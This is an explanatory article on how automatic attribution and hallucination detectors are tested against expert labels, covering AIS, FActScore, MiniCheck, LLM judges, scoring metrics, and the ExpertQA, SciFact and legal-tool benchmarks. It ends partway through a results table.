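# Testing automatic attribution and hallucination detectors against expert labels

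## What does it mean to test a detector of unsupported claims?

Language models make some statements that are false and, now that many of them attach citations, others that the cited page does not support. Attribution detectors and hallucination detectors are programs that look for these faults. A detector takes one statement from an answer, usually with a passage of text to check it against, and returns a verdict. Checking by hand is slow and expensive. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, paid about $4 to have a single machine-written biography of 110 to 150 words checked. A detector is far cheaper, but researchers can only tell whether its verdicts are any good by comparing them with human judgement. They collect statements, ask people to label them, run the detector on the same statements and count how often the verdicts match the labels.

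A *claim* is a statement in a model's answer, usually one sentence, that a person or program judges on its own. The *evidence* is the passage or page they check it against. *Support*, also called attribution, means that the evidence backs the whole claim, while *factuality* means that the claim is true.

### Support and truth

An invented case shows how much the two can differ. Someone asks a chatbot about Mont Blanc, and it replies in four sentences, all citing one web page. The page reads, "Mont Blanc, on the border of France and Italy, rises 4,087 metres above sea level. Jacques Balmat and Michel-Gabriel Paccard made the first ascent in 1786." The mountain is about 4,807 metres high, but whoever typed the page swapped two digits.

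| Claim in the chatbot's answer | Does the page support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Balmat and Paccard first climbed Mont Blanc in 1786. | Yes | Yes |
| Mont Blanc is the highest mountain in the Alps. | No | Yes |
| Its summit is 4,087 metres above sea level. | Yes | No |
| No woman reached the summit before 1900. | No | No |

A detector of support should pass the wrong height, but it should flag the correct statement about the Alps because the page contains nothing about other mountains. A reader who follows a citation should find the claim there. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) point out in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* that a correct answer can have citations that don't support it, so a test of correctness alone would miss the fault.

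The standard definition of support is "attributable to identified sources" (AIS), from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A statement *s* is attributable to the cited passages *P* if an ordinary hearer would, with some chosen level of confidence, agree to the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". The hearer reads *s* in its context. For example, if a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old", the hearer judges the full proposition that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* appeared. All of the information in *s* has to be in *P* or follow from it. If one detail is altered, or missing context makes the wording misleading, *s* is not attributable.

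Rashkin and colleagues had their annotators work in two steps. Annotators first decided whether they could understand the statement without its source, because people who can see the source tend to fill in what a vague statement leaves out. They saw the source only in the second step. Some cases were still hard to judge. For example, a passage might give the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim might be that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The reader has to add up the numbers and also know that these three films are the trilogy, and people differ in what they know. Annotators could also flag an item if its source took expert knowledge to understand, and flagged items were dropped. Such items are presumably common in benchmarks like *ExpertQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which was built from specialists' own questions.

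AIS deliberately excludes factuality. Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) also exclude it in *TRUE*, because what counts as true in the world depends on the judge's knowledge and beliefs, whereas comparing two texts is a better-defined task. But anyone who checks factuality also checks against something, such as an encyclopedia, a web search or professional training. Min and colleagues build this into their definition and count a fact as correct if a knowledge source that users trust supports it. Factuality in that sense is support from a larger and more reliable body of evidence. Malaviya and colleagues asked their experts about support and factuality separately.

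The literature uses terms loosely. *TRUE* treats "consistent", "grounded", "faithful" and "factual" as synonyms. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, which ranks detectors on LLM-AggreFact's eleven pooled datasets, uses "grounded factuality" to mean support. "Hallucination" can mean a departure from a given document or a false statement made from memory.

### How detectors work

**Entailment models** are trained for natural language inference, using pairs of short texts labeled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Given a new pair, they output a probability for each of the three relations. To detect unsupported claims, researchers enter the evidence as the first text and the claim as the second, then use the probability that the claim follows. Contradiction and "neither" both count as unsupported. *TRUE* compared twelve automatic methods on eleven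 datasets and found large entailment models among the strongest, though every approach had trouble with long inputs. One workaround, which Opitz (2024) describes in *Schroedinger's Threshold*, is to score pairs of sentences from the two texts, keep the highest entailment probabilities and average them.

AutoAIS runs the AIS test with an entailment model instead of a human annotator. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, found that its scores had a correlation of 0.74 with human scores, and that it had some tendency to pass sentences that people had rejected. Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Attributed Question Answering*, found a correlation of 0.96 when they compared the average scores of whole systems, but a much lower and more erratic one for single answers within one system. A method can evidently rank systems correctly while misjudging many claims, because its errors average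 out.

**Purpose-trained checkers** learn from examples made for this job. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, thought ordinary entailment data too easy, since one sentence from a language model may contain several facts, each resting on different parts of a document. They made harder data with the help of OpenAI's models:

1. GPT-3.5 splits a human-written claim into *atomic claims*, each cut down to a single fact.
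2. For every atomic claim, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when taken together.
3. GPT-4 works all the sentences into a document, which gives an example of a supported claim.
4. GPT-4 writes the document again with one sentence left out. If a further check confirms that the fact no longer follows, this gives an unsupported example that looks almost the same.

A second method starts from real documents and deletes sentences from them. Tang and colleagues used about 14,000 such examples, plus 21,000 from an entailment dataset, to train a model with 770 million parameters, far fewer than a typical chatbot has. The model scores each pair of document and claim, and a score above 0.5 means "supported". If there are several documents, only one needs to support the claim. In 2024 the model came within a point of GPT-4 at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. The checker *ThinknCheck*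 (2026) has a billion parameters and writes out its reasoning before the verdict.

Since then, "decision models" have appeared, which do not fit neatly into the older categories. They take a typed question with a fixed list of answers and return one of the answers with a probability, without writing any text. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that decision models held the top five places on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard in November 2026. Hobbs and Hinson's company sells a checker that uses such models as components.

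**LLM judges** are general language models prompted with the evidence, the claim and a request for a verdict. They need no special training, and the prompt defines what counts as support. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to go by the evidence alone and to reject a claim if any important part of it was missing, contradicted or exaggerated. A true claim that does not follow from the document therefore counts as unsupported. Before publication, they noticed that their instructions to a rival decision model, Jev, listed wrong names as grounds for rejection, while the prompt for GPT-6 Astra did not. They added this to GPT-6 Astra's prompt and ran it again. The usual complaint about LLM judges is their price. GPT-6 Astra cost $8.93 per thousand claims, and Jev cost about five cents. Ding and colleagues likewise put an LLM judge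 at roughly a hundred times the cost of the smaller scorers, and add that its verdicts can change from one run to the next.

Any of these methods can serve as one part of a longer procedure, and the best-known procedure for factuality is FActScore. It splits an answer into atomic claims, retrieves passages for each from a trusted source (Wikipedia, in the original), asks a language model whether the atomic claim is true or false given the passages, and averages:

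FActScore of an answer = supported atomic claims ÷ all atomic claims

A model's score is the mean over the questions it answers. If the chatbot had dated the Mont Blanc ascent to 1787, the whole sentence would fail the AIS test. FActScore would split it into three atomic claims (Balmat took part, Paccard took part, the year was 1787) and give it two thirds. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, restates the method's assumptions: nobody could dispute whether the source supports an atomic claim, all atomic claims matter equally, and the source does not conflict with itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions. Min and colleagues themselves say that the method does not suit nuanced or debatable facts, which seriously limits its use for questions from law or medicine.

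The best automatic versions came within two percentage points of the human FActScore, but a close match in overall scores does not show near-perfect detection. For biographies by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, the human score was 42.5%. Labelling facts at random gave a score of 50%, an error of only 7.5 points, while one of the serious candidates, which used retrieval and a language model, was off by 14.1 points. Testing whether a detector is right about individual claims requires comparing its verdicts with the human ones claim by claim.

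### How a detector is scored

Suppose experts have labelled 100 claims, 80 as supported and 20 as unsupported. This mix is realistic, since Hobbs and Hinson count 2,971 supported and 731 unsupported claims in ExpertQA's part of the LLM-AggreFact test set. A detector then classifies each of the 100 claims as supported or unsupported.

| | Detector passes the claim | Detector flags the claim | Total |
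|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: supported | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Experts: unsupported | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

The detector's verdicts match the experts' labels on 82 claims out of 100. A useless program that passes everything would match on 80, so plain accuracy is a poor guide when one class is rare. The usual measures treat the class of interest as "positive". *Precision* is the share of the detector's positive verdicts that match the labels. *Recall* is the share of the positive labels that the detector finds. *F1* combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. *Macro-F1* is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, and *balanced accuracy* is the average of the two recalls.

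| Measure | Calculation | This detector | Passing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, "supported" positive | 72 ÷ 82 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Recall, "supported" positive | 72 ÷ 80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| F1, "supported" positive | | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Precision, "unsupported" positive | 10 ÷ 18 | 0.56 | none (no flags) |
| Recall, "unsupported" positive | 10 ÷ 20 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| F1, "unsupported" positive | | 0.53 | 0.00 |
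| Macro-F1 | (0.89 + 0.53) ÷ 2 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Balanced accuracy | (0.90 + 0.50) ÷ 2 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

With "supported" as the positive class, the detector and the useless program have the same F1, but their macro-F1 and balanced accuracy clearly differ.

Papers differ in which class they treat as positive. Malaviya and colleagues treat "supported" as positive when they score AutoAIS, while *TRUE* aims to detect inconsistent texts, so its positive class is "unsupported". High recall therefore means rarely rejecting supported claims in the first case and rarely accepting unsupported ones in the second. The detector in the table has a recall of 0.90 or 0.50, depending on which class is positive. Macro-F1 and balanced accuracy are the same either way.

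The LLM-AggreFact leaderboard computes balanced accuracy for each of its eleven datasets and takes the plain mean. The best systems scored near 79% in November 2026. Hobbs and Hinson put a 95% interval about two points wide around their own 79.51, so differences of a few tenths mean little. The score also depends on the averaging method. Jev scored 79.3% when Do Rosario and Atef pooled all their claims into one table, but its mean over datasets, from the same verdicts, was 73.3%. They also found that Jev and GPT-6 Astra were within a point of each other in balanced accuracy, although Jev passed 23% of the claims that annotators had marked unsupported and GPT-6 Astra passed 14%. That difference matters most to someone who wants a guard against bad citations.

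All these measures need firm verdicts, but many detectors produce scores, which become verdicts only after someone chooses a threshold. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the share of all possible pairs of one supported and one unsupported claim in which the supported claim has the higher score, with ties counting half. The example has 80 × 20 = 1,600 such pairs. A perfect detector gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5, and AUROC is the same whichever class is treated as positive. It suits comparisons between detectors whose scores run on different scales, but not a judge that returns only "yes" or "no".

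To use a detector, though, someone has to choose a threshold, and Opitz found that a detector with a good AUROC can then classify very poorly. He chose thresholds using some of the *TRUE* datasets and applied them to the others. On one set of news summaries, FactCC, an early purpose-trained checker, had an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of 18.4%. A program that rejected every summary would have had the same accuracy, since 81.6% of the summaries were consistent with their sources.

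### What the labels contribute

Each of these scores measures agreement with the labels, so it measures correctness only as far as the labels are correct. For example, a labeller who knows that Mont Blanc is the highest mountain in the Alps may mark that claim "supported" without noticing that the page doesn't mention it. A detector that flags the claim is right by the AIS definition but loses a point, while a detector that repeats the labeller's mistake gains one. In the table of 100 claims, each unsupported claim is worth 2.5 percentage points of balanced accuracy, against about 0.6 for a supported one, so a wrong label in the rare class distorts the score most.

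Such slips do happen. Min and colleagues rechecked 30 facts that their annotators had marked as not supported and attributed 10% of them to annotation error. *ThinknCheck* reports that about 21% of the labels in LLM-AggreFact's development set differed from the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Its developers trained only on the examples where the two agreed and did not explain the discrepancy. Some of the disagreements are surely mistakes by GPT-4o-mini, but others may be wrong labels or claims on which careful people would disagree. The 21% figure does not show how many there are of each.

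## How are benchmarks with expert questions and expert labels built?

To test a detector on specialist material, researchers need answers full of specialist claims and people who can judge them. For ExpertQA, Malaviya and colleagues asked specialists in 32 fields to write questions, then collected answers from AI systems. The specialist who wrote each question judged its answer sentence by sentence. The benchmark has 2,177 questions, each with one judged answer.

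### The experts and their questions

Malaviya and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Experts needed formal education in their field and at least three years of work in it. Nurses and paralegals with three years in the job could therefore qualify, as could surgeons and judges. The participants came from 26 countries, mostly in Europe, the Americas and Africa. The researchers took their initial list of fields from the names of university departments, then kept only those with enough experts, so some rarer specialisms are missing.

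Each expert wrote five questions that had come up at work or that they were curious about. They were told to write difficult technical questions that a single web page might not answer in full. At least two of the five had to describe a hypothetical scenario. Experts could assign more than one type to a question, so the counts below add up to more than 2,177.

| Type of question | Count | Example, in brief |
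|---|---|---|
| Has a single clear answer | 444 | Why gallic acid has an affinity with trivalent iron ions |
| Open-ended, possibly ambiguous | 528 | How people in the United States regard Received Pronunciation |
| Asks for a summary of a topic | 371 | How neuroscience bears on the computational theory of mind |
| Asks for advice on a problem | 251 | Singing exercises for a teenager with puberphonia |
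| Describes a scenario | 853 | Whether music therapy can help an autistic child who is sensitive to noise |
| Asks for a list of resources | 160 | How to research the mother's role in a book of Anne Sexton's poems |
| Asks for an opinion | 207 | What strengthens social cohesion |

Only about a fifth of the questions have a single clear answer. Answers to many of the others tend to include claims that nobody could simply look up, and two good specialists might judge those claims differently.

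The paper puts the number of experts at 524 in the main text but 484 in the abstract, including the abstract that Malaviya and colleagues published in the 2024 conference proceedings. It also says that 92% of the question writers judged at least one answer, and 484 is 92% of 524. Most likely, 524 people wrote questions and 484 of them returned to judge answers. Five questions from each of 524 people would make 2,620. The question file that Malaviya and colleagues released has 2,507, of which 2,177 have a judged answer. The researchers removed some questions by hand because they were incoherent or did not belong to the field, and others presumably dropped out when their writers did not return.

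### From questions to claims

The answers came from six systems from 2023, which attached citations in different ways. Four of them used either Google search results or Sphere, a large fixed copy of part of the web.

| System | How it produces citations | Answers in ExpertQA | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | Writes the answer and the web addresses from memory | 174 | 0% |
| Bing Chat | Microsoft's commercial chatbot; details not public | 470 | Almost never |
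| Search first, Google | GPT-4 answers from passages that a search has found | 452 | 23% |
| Search first, Sphere | The same, with passages from Sphere | 279 | 38% |
| Cite afterwards, Google | GPT-4 answers without sources, then a search looks for evidence for each sentence | 399 | 0% |
| Cite afterwards, Sphere | The same, with passages from Sphere | 403 | 0% |

Malaviya and colleagues meant to draw equally on all six systems, but they took fewer answers from GPT-4 because the web addresses it gave from memory often didn't work. They left out answers in which a system declined to reply. A standard program split the rest into sentences, and each sentence counted as a claim, with at most ten claims allowed per answer. The average answer has 5.79 claims, for a total of about 12,600. The program sometimes failed on lists and tables, so a small number of claims are very long and hard to judge.

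### What the experts marked

The expert first rated the usefulness of the whole answer and then judged each claim on five further properties.

| Property | What the expert decided | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Does the answer help with the question? | Useful; partially useful; not useful at all |
| Support | Does the evidence back the claim? | Complete; partial; incomplete; missing; not applicable |
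| Informativeness | Is the claim relevant to the question? | Very relevant; a bit relevant; not too important; uninformative |
| Factuality | Is every word of the claim correct? | Definitely correct; probably correct; unsure; likely incorrect; definitely incorrect |
| Source reliability | Does the evidence come from a website the expert would rely on? | Reliable; somewhat reliable; not reliable at all |
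| Cite-worthiness | Does the claim need a citation? | Yes; no |

The rules for support are close to the AIS definition. If the system supplied a passage, experts judged the claim against that passage alone. If it gave only a link, they opened the page but did not explore the rest of the site. They were told to skim long documents and search them for keywords. They considered multiple sources for a claim together, and the evidence did not have to state common-sense knowledge. The label "missing" meant that the claim had no evidence, and "not applicable" meant that the link was dead. Experts who chose "partial" also had to identify the unsupported phrase and explain what was wrong with it.

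To judge whether a claim was factual, experts could use their professional knowledge, the evidence on the screen and a little browsing, but they were asked to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim. The label "definitely correct" meant that the expert was absolutely sure of every word. Experts may have found it hard to judge factuality separately from support, because they had just read the evidence and could use it to decide whether a claim was true.

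After labelling a claim, the expert rewrote it to make it correct and supported, or deleted it if it added nothing. The expert also removed poor evidence but did not have to find better evidence, and then went over the complete revised answer. Malaviya and colleagues use these revised answers as a separate dataset for training and testing systems that write long answers. A detector test uses the original claims and their labels.

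Experts earned $15 an hour, plus a bonus if the work took longer than planned, and spent an average of 13.83 minutes on each answer. That comes to about $3.50 per answer, or $7,500 for the 2,177 answers, before bonuses, platform fees and the cost of collecting the questions. The average time per answer allows only about 2.4 minutes per claim, including the revision. An expert who used the full two or three minutes to check each fact would have had no time for anything else, so most factuality labels must be quick professional opinions. The paper describes them as a best effort.

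### What the experts found in 2023

The results are mainly of historical interest because all six systems are long out of date, but they show what kinds of claims detectors are tested on in this benchmark. The experts found about 35% of medical claims and about 31% of legal claims incompletely supported. About 51% of medical claims cited sources that the experts did not rate "reliable", including sources they rated "somewhat reliable". For one question about breast cancer, the evidence was a blog comment.

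In ExpertQA, experts rated 87 to 89% of the answers that GPT-4 wrote from memory as useful, against 73 to 80% for Bing Chat and the systems that searched first. GPT-4 cited plausible websites, such as NASA's for astronomy, but more than 60% of the time the page had nothing to do with the claim. The systems that searched first supported their claims more completely, though they left 18% of the claims that needed a citation without one. Two other systems added citations after writing the answer. They gave a source for every claim, but more often one that did not fully support it. These two systems wrote 802 of the 2,177 answers, so many of the unsupported claims in ExpertQA are paired with a passage that the model had not seen when it wrote them. Misreading a provided document is a different kind of mistake, and a detector could be good at catching one kind and bad at the other.

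Experts marked just over half of all claims "definitely correct", but in many fields the share rises above 85% once "probably correct" is included. Much of the gap reflects how sure the experts felt, and Malaviya and colleagues suggest that the experts had too little time to be more confident. To test factuality detectors, the researchers reduced the five levels to two, counting "definitely" and "probably correct" as true and everything else as false. A true claim therefore counts as false if the expert was "unsure" about it.

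### What the design gains and gives up

Having experts judge answers to their own questions makes the setting realistic, because they know what they meant and what a useful reply would contain. However, Malaviya and colleagues note that questions written on request may differ from those specialists type into a search engine or chatbot, and they had no access to records of such queries. Experts asked for questions they are curious about also may not know the answers. A chemist can probably judge most claims about gallic acid, but a physicist who asks how one might observe a hypothetical violation of a symmetry may have no firm view on the reply. The researchers recorded each participant's field, but this does not show whether the expert knew the answer to a particular question.

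Using one expert per answer allowed ExpertQA to cover 32 fields. With the same number of judgements, three experts could have labelled each of about 725 answers, and that smaller benchmark would show where specialists disagree. In ExpertQA, readers can't tell a mistake or an unusual opinion from a well-founded verdict, because there is no second judgement apart from the researchers' spot check in two fields. Finding a second suitable expert would be hard for many questions, because specialists within one field often know quite different things.

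Sentences are easy to extract and to read in context. Malaviya and colleagues considered using atomic claims instead but decided that labelling them would cost too much. But one wrong detail decides the label of a whole sentence. When experts marked support as "partial", they wrote a note naming the phrase at fault, which recovers some of the lost detail. The factuality labels have no such note.

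The limit of ten claims kept the work manageable. At the average pace, an expert needs about 24 minutes for an answer with ten claims and would need more than an hour for one with thirty. But the limit also means that ExpertQA has no long reports, in which a claim may depend on something several paragraphs earlier. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how well a detector works on the much longer documents that AI systems now write.

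Removing refusals makes sense because they contain nothing to check, but it distorts comparisons between the systems. The system that searched Sphere before answering declined 38% of the time, as its instructions told it to when the passages were not good enough. The experts therefore saw its work only on questions where it had found promising passages, while GPT-4 on its own had to answer every question. The effect on detectors is probably smaller, but the benchmark likely contains fewer badly supported claims than it would if the system had always been made to answer.

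### Two other designs

In *Fact or Fiction*, Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) built SciFact, a collection of scientific claims with labels showing whether a paper's abstract supports them. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) graded the answers of commercial legal research tools by hand.

| | ExpertQA | SciFact | Legal study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the questions or claims | 524 specialists, mostly from their own work or curiosity | 23 people, 15 of them undergraduates, from sentences in papers | The researchers, who also took 40 questions from existing sets |
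| Who labelled | The person who asked the question | 13 people, never on their own claims | Labellers with legal expertise |
| Labels per item | One | One, with a second for 232 pairs | One, with a second for 48 answers |
| What gets a label | A sentence | A claim paired with one abstract | A whole answer |
| Size | About 12,600 claims | 1,409 claims | 202 questions put to four systems |
| Cost | About $3.50 per answer | Not stated | "Expensive and time-consuming" |

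**SciFact** starts from the citations that scientists put in their own papers:

1. The researchers pick articles from well-regarded journals such as *Cell* and *JAMA*, and find sentences in later papers that cite them.
2. A writer turns such a sentence into up to three short claims, each about one finding, without seeing the abstract of the cited article. For example, a long sentence about future studies yields the claim that IL-6 signalling plays a major role in atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease.
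3. Another person reads the abstract and marks the claim as supported, refuted or neither.
4. If the label is "supported" or "refuted", that person also marks the smallest set of sentences that justifies it.

In SciFact, the citation shows where the evidence should be, and an abstract takes only a few minutes to read. SciFact also marks the sentences behind a label, so anyone who doubts the label can check them directly. This is an advantage over ExpertQA, where a label of "complete" does not point to any part of the evidence.

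Scientists seldom cite a paper for the opposite of what it found, so this method produces almost no refuted claims. Wadden and colleagues had a specialist in language processing write them by reversing existing claims. For example, the claim that a high count of small red blood cells protects against severe anaemia was changed to say that it raises vulnerability to it. The specialist avoided words like "not", which a model could learn to spot without reading the evidence. To check for subtler clues in the wording, the researchers trained a model on the claims alone. It got 44.5% of the labels right, against 75.7% for a similar model that also saw the evidence. Answering "supported" every time would have been right for about 41% of the claims in that test, so the wording alone was of little help in predicting the labels. People wrote all the claims in SciFact, and a detector that handles them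 well may do worse on the vaguer sentences that language models produce.

Wadden and colleagues overstate their writers' expertise by calling the claims "expert-written". Most of the writers were undergraduates in the life sciences, and the four people the paper calls experts specialised in processing scientific text by computer. The project made up for this with supervision. Student writers trained in person, and the experts sent weak claims back for rewriting. Labellers had to pass a ten-question quiz, after which an expert reviewed their work until it was reliable. When people labelled 232 pairs a second time, their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. ExpertQA used people with more knowledge of the field but gave them little supervision beyond written instructions and a video.

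SciFact has no factuality labels. Wadden and colleagues thought that deciding whether a scientific claim is true would take a systematic review by a team of experts, so they asked only what each abstract shows. The two or three minutes that ExpertQA allows look very short by that standard, though the comparison is a little unfair because many of ExpertQA's claims are textbook knowledge that a specialist can judge at once. For claims at the edge of a field, however, Wadden and colleagues' caution seems right, and I would trust ExpertQA's support labels more than its factuality labels.

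In the **legal study**, Magesh and colleagues measured how often research products sold to lawyers hallucinate. They tested Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, two tools from Thomson Reuters (Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI), and GPT-4 for comparison. They did not test detectors, but a test of detectors needs graded answers like theirs.

Of the 202 questions, 80 concern general legal research and 70 concern law that varies by place or has changed. Another 30 ask for simple facts about cases, and 22 rest on a false premise, such as a request for a case in which a pedestrian could be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels. With one exception, the researchers registered the questions publicly before running them, so they could not pick questions because the tools got them wrong. Many of the questions target known weaknesses, so the error rates may not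 match those in everyday legal work.

Graders first decided whether an answer was correct, incorrect or a refusal. If it was correct, they also looked at its citations. Suppose the question is whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

| Answer | Code | Final label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Correct and grounded | Accurate |
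| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Correct but misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct but ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No | Incorrect | Hallucinated |
| The tool declines to answer | Refusal | Incomplete |

The label "hallucinated" therefore covers both false statements and bad citations, which ExpertQA treats separately. Testing whether a detector can tell if sources support these answers would require going back to the separate codes, which do not record how well the incorrect answers were grounded.

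"Grounded" also has a stricter meaning here than in computer science. The source must match the answer and also be law that applies to the question. In one case, Lexis+ AI described the "undue burden" test for abortion laws and linked to a real decision that discussed it. The graders marked the answer as a hallucination because the Supreme Court had overruled that test in 2022. A detector that only compares the answer with the linked decision could easily miss this error. Catching it requires knowing which decisions are still valid law, which is a good reason to have lawyers do the labelling.

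Each answer gets one label, and a single false statement makes the whole answer a hallucination, so longer answers are more likely to be labeled as hallucinations. Westlaw's tool hallucinated in about a third of its answers and Lexis+ AI in about a sixth, but Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219. These rates don't show which tool makes more errors per sentence, but labels on separate claims would.

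In *Hallucination-Free?*, one of three labellers graded each answer. A fourth, who had not seen their labels or discussed the task with them, then graded 48 answers using only the written rules. The two sets of labels agreed 85.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. This is a demanding check, because people who work together can develop shared habits that are not in the rules. The paper's 2024 preprint adds that the researchers later rechecked every hallucination label, which raised the measured accuracy of Ask Practical Law AI from 19% to 20%. Such careful labelling limits the size of a benchmark. The researchers had to paste each question into the legal products by hand and read every cited case closely, while the products kept changing during the study.

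## How well do automatic detectors match expert labels?

Malaviya and colleagues, who created ExpertQA, ran the first tests of detectors on it in 2023, using an entailment model to judge support and FActScore to judge factuality. Newer detectors have replaced both. Many of these do well on other benchmarks but match the experts' original labels on ExpertQA only slightly more often than guessing would. Some published scores make detectors look better than this because most claims in ExpertQA are supported and true, so a detector can score well by approving nearly everything.

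### The entailment model

Malaviya and colleagues used an entailment model with 11 billion parameters that the *TRUE* team had trained. The model can take at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) as input. When the evidence was longer, they split it into sentences and kept the two with the highest entailment scores.

All scores here treat "supported" as the positive class. The model's precision was 0.88, meaning that experts agreed with 88% of the claims it labeled as supported. But it identified only 38% of the claims that experts considered supported. After Malaviya and colleagues fine-tuned the model by training it further on part of ExpertQA, its F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.86.

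| System that wrote the answer | Precision before | Recall before | F1 before | Precision after | Recall after | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Bing Chat | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Search first, Google | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Search first, Sphere | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
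| Cite afterwards, Google | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Cite afterwards, Sphere | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| All | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

Before fine-tuning, the detector's recall was 0.74 for the system that searched Google first and 0.17 for the one that added citations from Google afterwards. Both systems used GPT-4 to write the text and took evidence from Google in passages of the same length. Differences in wording most likely explain the gap. Sentences written from a passage tend to stay close to it, which makes entailment easy to recognise, while sentences written from memory may make the same point in other words or in more detail. The experts accepted many such matches that the detector rejected. The scores do not show whether the detector was too strict or the experts were too lenient.

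The row for GPT-4 alone deserves little weight because only 149 of that system's claims in all of ExpertQA were both worth citing and fully supported.

### What a detector scores by approving everything

A program that approves every claim can have a high F1, so an F1 of 0.86 does not mean the problem is nearly solved. FActScore's results show this most clearly.

On ExpertQA, Malaviya and colleagues ran FActScore with Google in place of Wikipedia. They used GPT-3.5 to judge each atomic claim against the top three passages, then called the whole claim true or false using an average of 0.5 as the threshold. Their overall score pools both classes, so it equals accuracy.

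| | Accuracy | F1, "true" positive | F1, "false" positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 0.844 | 0.915 | 0.119 |
| Always "true", if 85% of claims are true | 0.850 | 0.919 | 0 |

The 85% figure is an assumption, but a reasonable one, since experts judged more than 85% of claims correct in many fields. At that rate, a program that always answers "true" has an accuracy of 85% and an F1 on true claims of 2 × 0.85 ÷ 1.85 = 0.919. FActScore does slightly worse on both measures, and its only advantage is that it detects a few false claims.

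FActScore caught about one false claim per 100 claims checked. This follows from its F1 of 0.119 on false claims and its 15.6 errors per 100 claims, because F1 equals 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + errors), where hits are the false claims it caught. The result holds whatever the true share of false claims is. Even if every error was a false claim that FActScore passed, there were at most about 17 false claims per 100. Always answering "true" would therefore have been right at least 83% of the time, and FActScore improved on that by one percentage point at best.

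Part of this failure comes from the scoring rule, which passes a sentence even if one of its three atomic claims is false, whereas the experts had to consider every word. The "false" class also includes claims the expert was unsure about, and no search can detect an expert's uncertainty. A stricter threshold would have caught more false claims but also flagged more true ones.

FActScore's F1 on false claims ranged from 0.068 for the system that searched Google first to 0.158 for the one that wrote from memory and cited Google afterwards. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 may be better at judging text that a similar model wrote from memory. The evidence for this is thin, because GPT-4 alone also wrote from memory, and the F1 on its false claims was 0.108, almost the same as the 0.106 for the system that searched Sphere first.

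The same check applies to the fine-tuned entailment model. Malaviya and colleagues don't report what share of the claims in their test split are supported, but *MiniCheck* reports about 80% for its own test half of ExpertQA, the same share as in the earlier example of 100 claims. At that share, always answering "supported" gives an F1 of 0.89, higher than the fine-tuned model's 0.86.

The published precision and recall also show roughly what fine-tuning did, if 80 claims in every 100 were supported:

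| Per 100 claims | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Always "supported" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims passed, out of 80 | 30 | 73 | 80 |
| Unsupported claims caught, out of 20 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| F1, "supported" positive | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

On these assumptions, the model learned mainly to label claims as supported. Its F1 rose by a third of a point while it became slightly worse at telling supported claims from unsupported ones. This conclusion depends on the 80% figure. If fewer than about 75% of the claims in Malaviya and colleagues' test split were supported, the fine-tuned model did beat the trivial program. A test with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims avoids this problem.

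### The same labels in equal numbers

Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) built such a test, *AttributionBench*, from claims, evidence and human labels in seven datasets, including ExpertQA. They converted the labels in every dataset to "attributable" or "not attributable", then selected claims so that each class made up half of each dataset. Four of the datasets together provided 13,322 claims for training, as well as claims for testing. They used the other three only for testing, to see whether a trained detector also worked on datasets it had not been trained on.

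When the classes are balanced, a detector that guesses at random gets a macro-F1 of about 50 out of 100, and one that always answers "attributable" gets 33. Li and colleagues tested about a dozen models, from small entailment models to GPT-4, and fine-tuned most of them.

| Dataset | Training claims | Test claims | Best macro-F1 without fine-tuning | Best macro-F1 with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
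| ExpertQA | 4,442 | 612 | 60.4 | 61.8 |
| Stanford-GenSearch (answers from AI search engines) | 4,784 | 600 | 74.0 | 82.8 |
| AttributedQA (short factual questions) | 2,000 | 230 | 85.2 | 84.3 |
| LFQA (questions from the forum "Explain Like I'm Five") | 2,096 | 168 | 80.4 | 90.5 |

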